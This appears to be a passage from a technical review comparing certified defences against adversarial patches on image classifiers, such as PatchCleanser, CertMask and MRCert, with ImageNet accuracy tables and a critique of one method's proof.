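PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, covers small parts of the picture instead of most of it. Its masks are chosen so that any patch of the assumed size fits completely under at least one of them. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes the procedure. The network first classifies the picture under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each masked picture whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask.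 If one of these pictures keeps its label under every second mask, the defence returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

To certify a clean picture, the defender checks that the network labels it correctly under each mask alone and under each pair of masks, which takes 666 classifications with 36 masks. If an attacker adds a patch, one mask hides it completely, and that view is identical to the clean picture under the same mask. The network therefore labels it correctly, and still does under any second mask. A view with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.

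This works with any classifier, so it allows a comparison of architectures. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PatchCleanser's results for three architectures on ImageNet, and the table shows them beside the voting method's results.

| Defence and network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting, ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% |
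| Strip voting, ViT-S | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% |
| Strip voting, ViT-B | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNetV2-50 | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ResMLP | 79.4% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

The table gives PatchCleanser's clean accuracy for a 2% patch, and this accuracy varies slightly with patch size. The ViT led by 8 to 9 points, and ResMLP, which has fixed weights, did about as well as the ResNet. Perhaps input-dependent weights help a network ignore a black square, as they help it ignore natural corruption. But ViT-B is about three times as large as a ResNet-50, so size could explain some of the lead.

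*CertMask* reports the highest certified accuracy of the recent papers, at 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% for patches of 1%, 2% and 3%, using a ViT and a single round of masks. However, its proof doesn't cover the vote that decides the final label. The masks hide every patch position a fixed number of times, say six. If the views disagree, the defence returns a label that exactly six of them support, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose there are 36 views and the patch flips 20 of the 30 in which it is visible. No label has exactly six votes, so the wrong label wins by 20 to 16. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but they don't rule out this result. PatchCleanser needs its second round of masks for such cases. Without a proof that covers the vote, *CertMask*'s figures should not count as certificates.

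PatchCleanser's 62.1%, published in 2022, is therefore the highest fully proven result among these for a 2% patch. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the same figure, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which deals with multi-label images, still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for single-label images.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation, which is that PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a picture the defender knows to be clean. In use, a picture may already contain a patch, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual test can never certify a picture whose patch fools the unprotected network. Their method checks combinations of up to four masks. If it certifies a picture that contains at most one patch of the assumed size, the label is the one the clean picture would have received.

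MRCert was tested on 500 attacked ImageNet pictures. Among those where the patch had fooled the unprotected ViT, it returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches (0.5% of the picture) and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. MRCert's guarantee against every possible patch covers 38.7% of clean test pictures for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, about 10 points higher than a recent voting method's.

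### What a defender can rely on

The one-patch attacks showed that an unmodified ViT can't be relied on to resist a local pattern. The choice of architecture matters more when a defence is added. ViTs did better than CNNs with attention-guided blocking, strip voting and PatchCleanser, and mostly better with PatchDrop and PatchShuffle. Someone who plans to use one of these methods has a good reason to choose a ViT, even if it is the weaker model without a defence.

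Empirical defences such as blocking and STRAP-ViT reduce accuracy only slightly and can stop an attacker who is unaware of them. But their success rates apply only to the attacks tested, and can be much lower against others, as AIBA shows. Ranking them against certified methods is therefore misleading. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do this when they compare their 78.8%, which is accuracy against one attack, with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, which is the minimum accuracy over all attacks within the limit.

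A certificate holds against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, but only for pictures that pass the test and patches up to the assumed size. It guarantees that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the network misclassifies the clean picture, a patched version can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. Neither PatchCURE nor the voting method they tested could certify any picture against two patches of 48 pixels or more, and MRCert needs certification against two such patches to guarantee certificates for pictures with one patch of that size.

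PatchCleanser's proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so it should also cover a backdoored model whose trigger fits under one mask, even if the defender does not know the backdoor exists. The guarantee does not cover blended or warping triggers, or triggers like AIBA's that occupy more of the image than the masks can hide.
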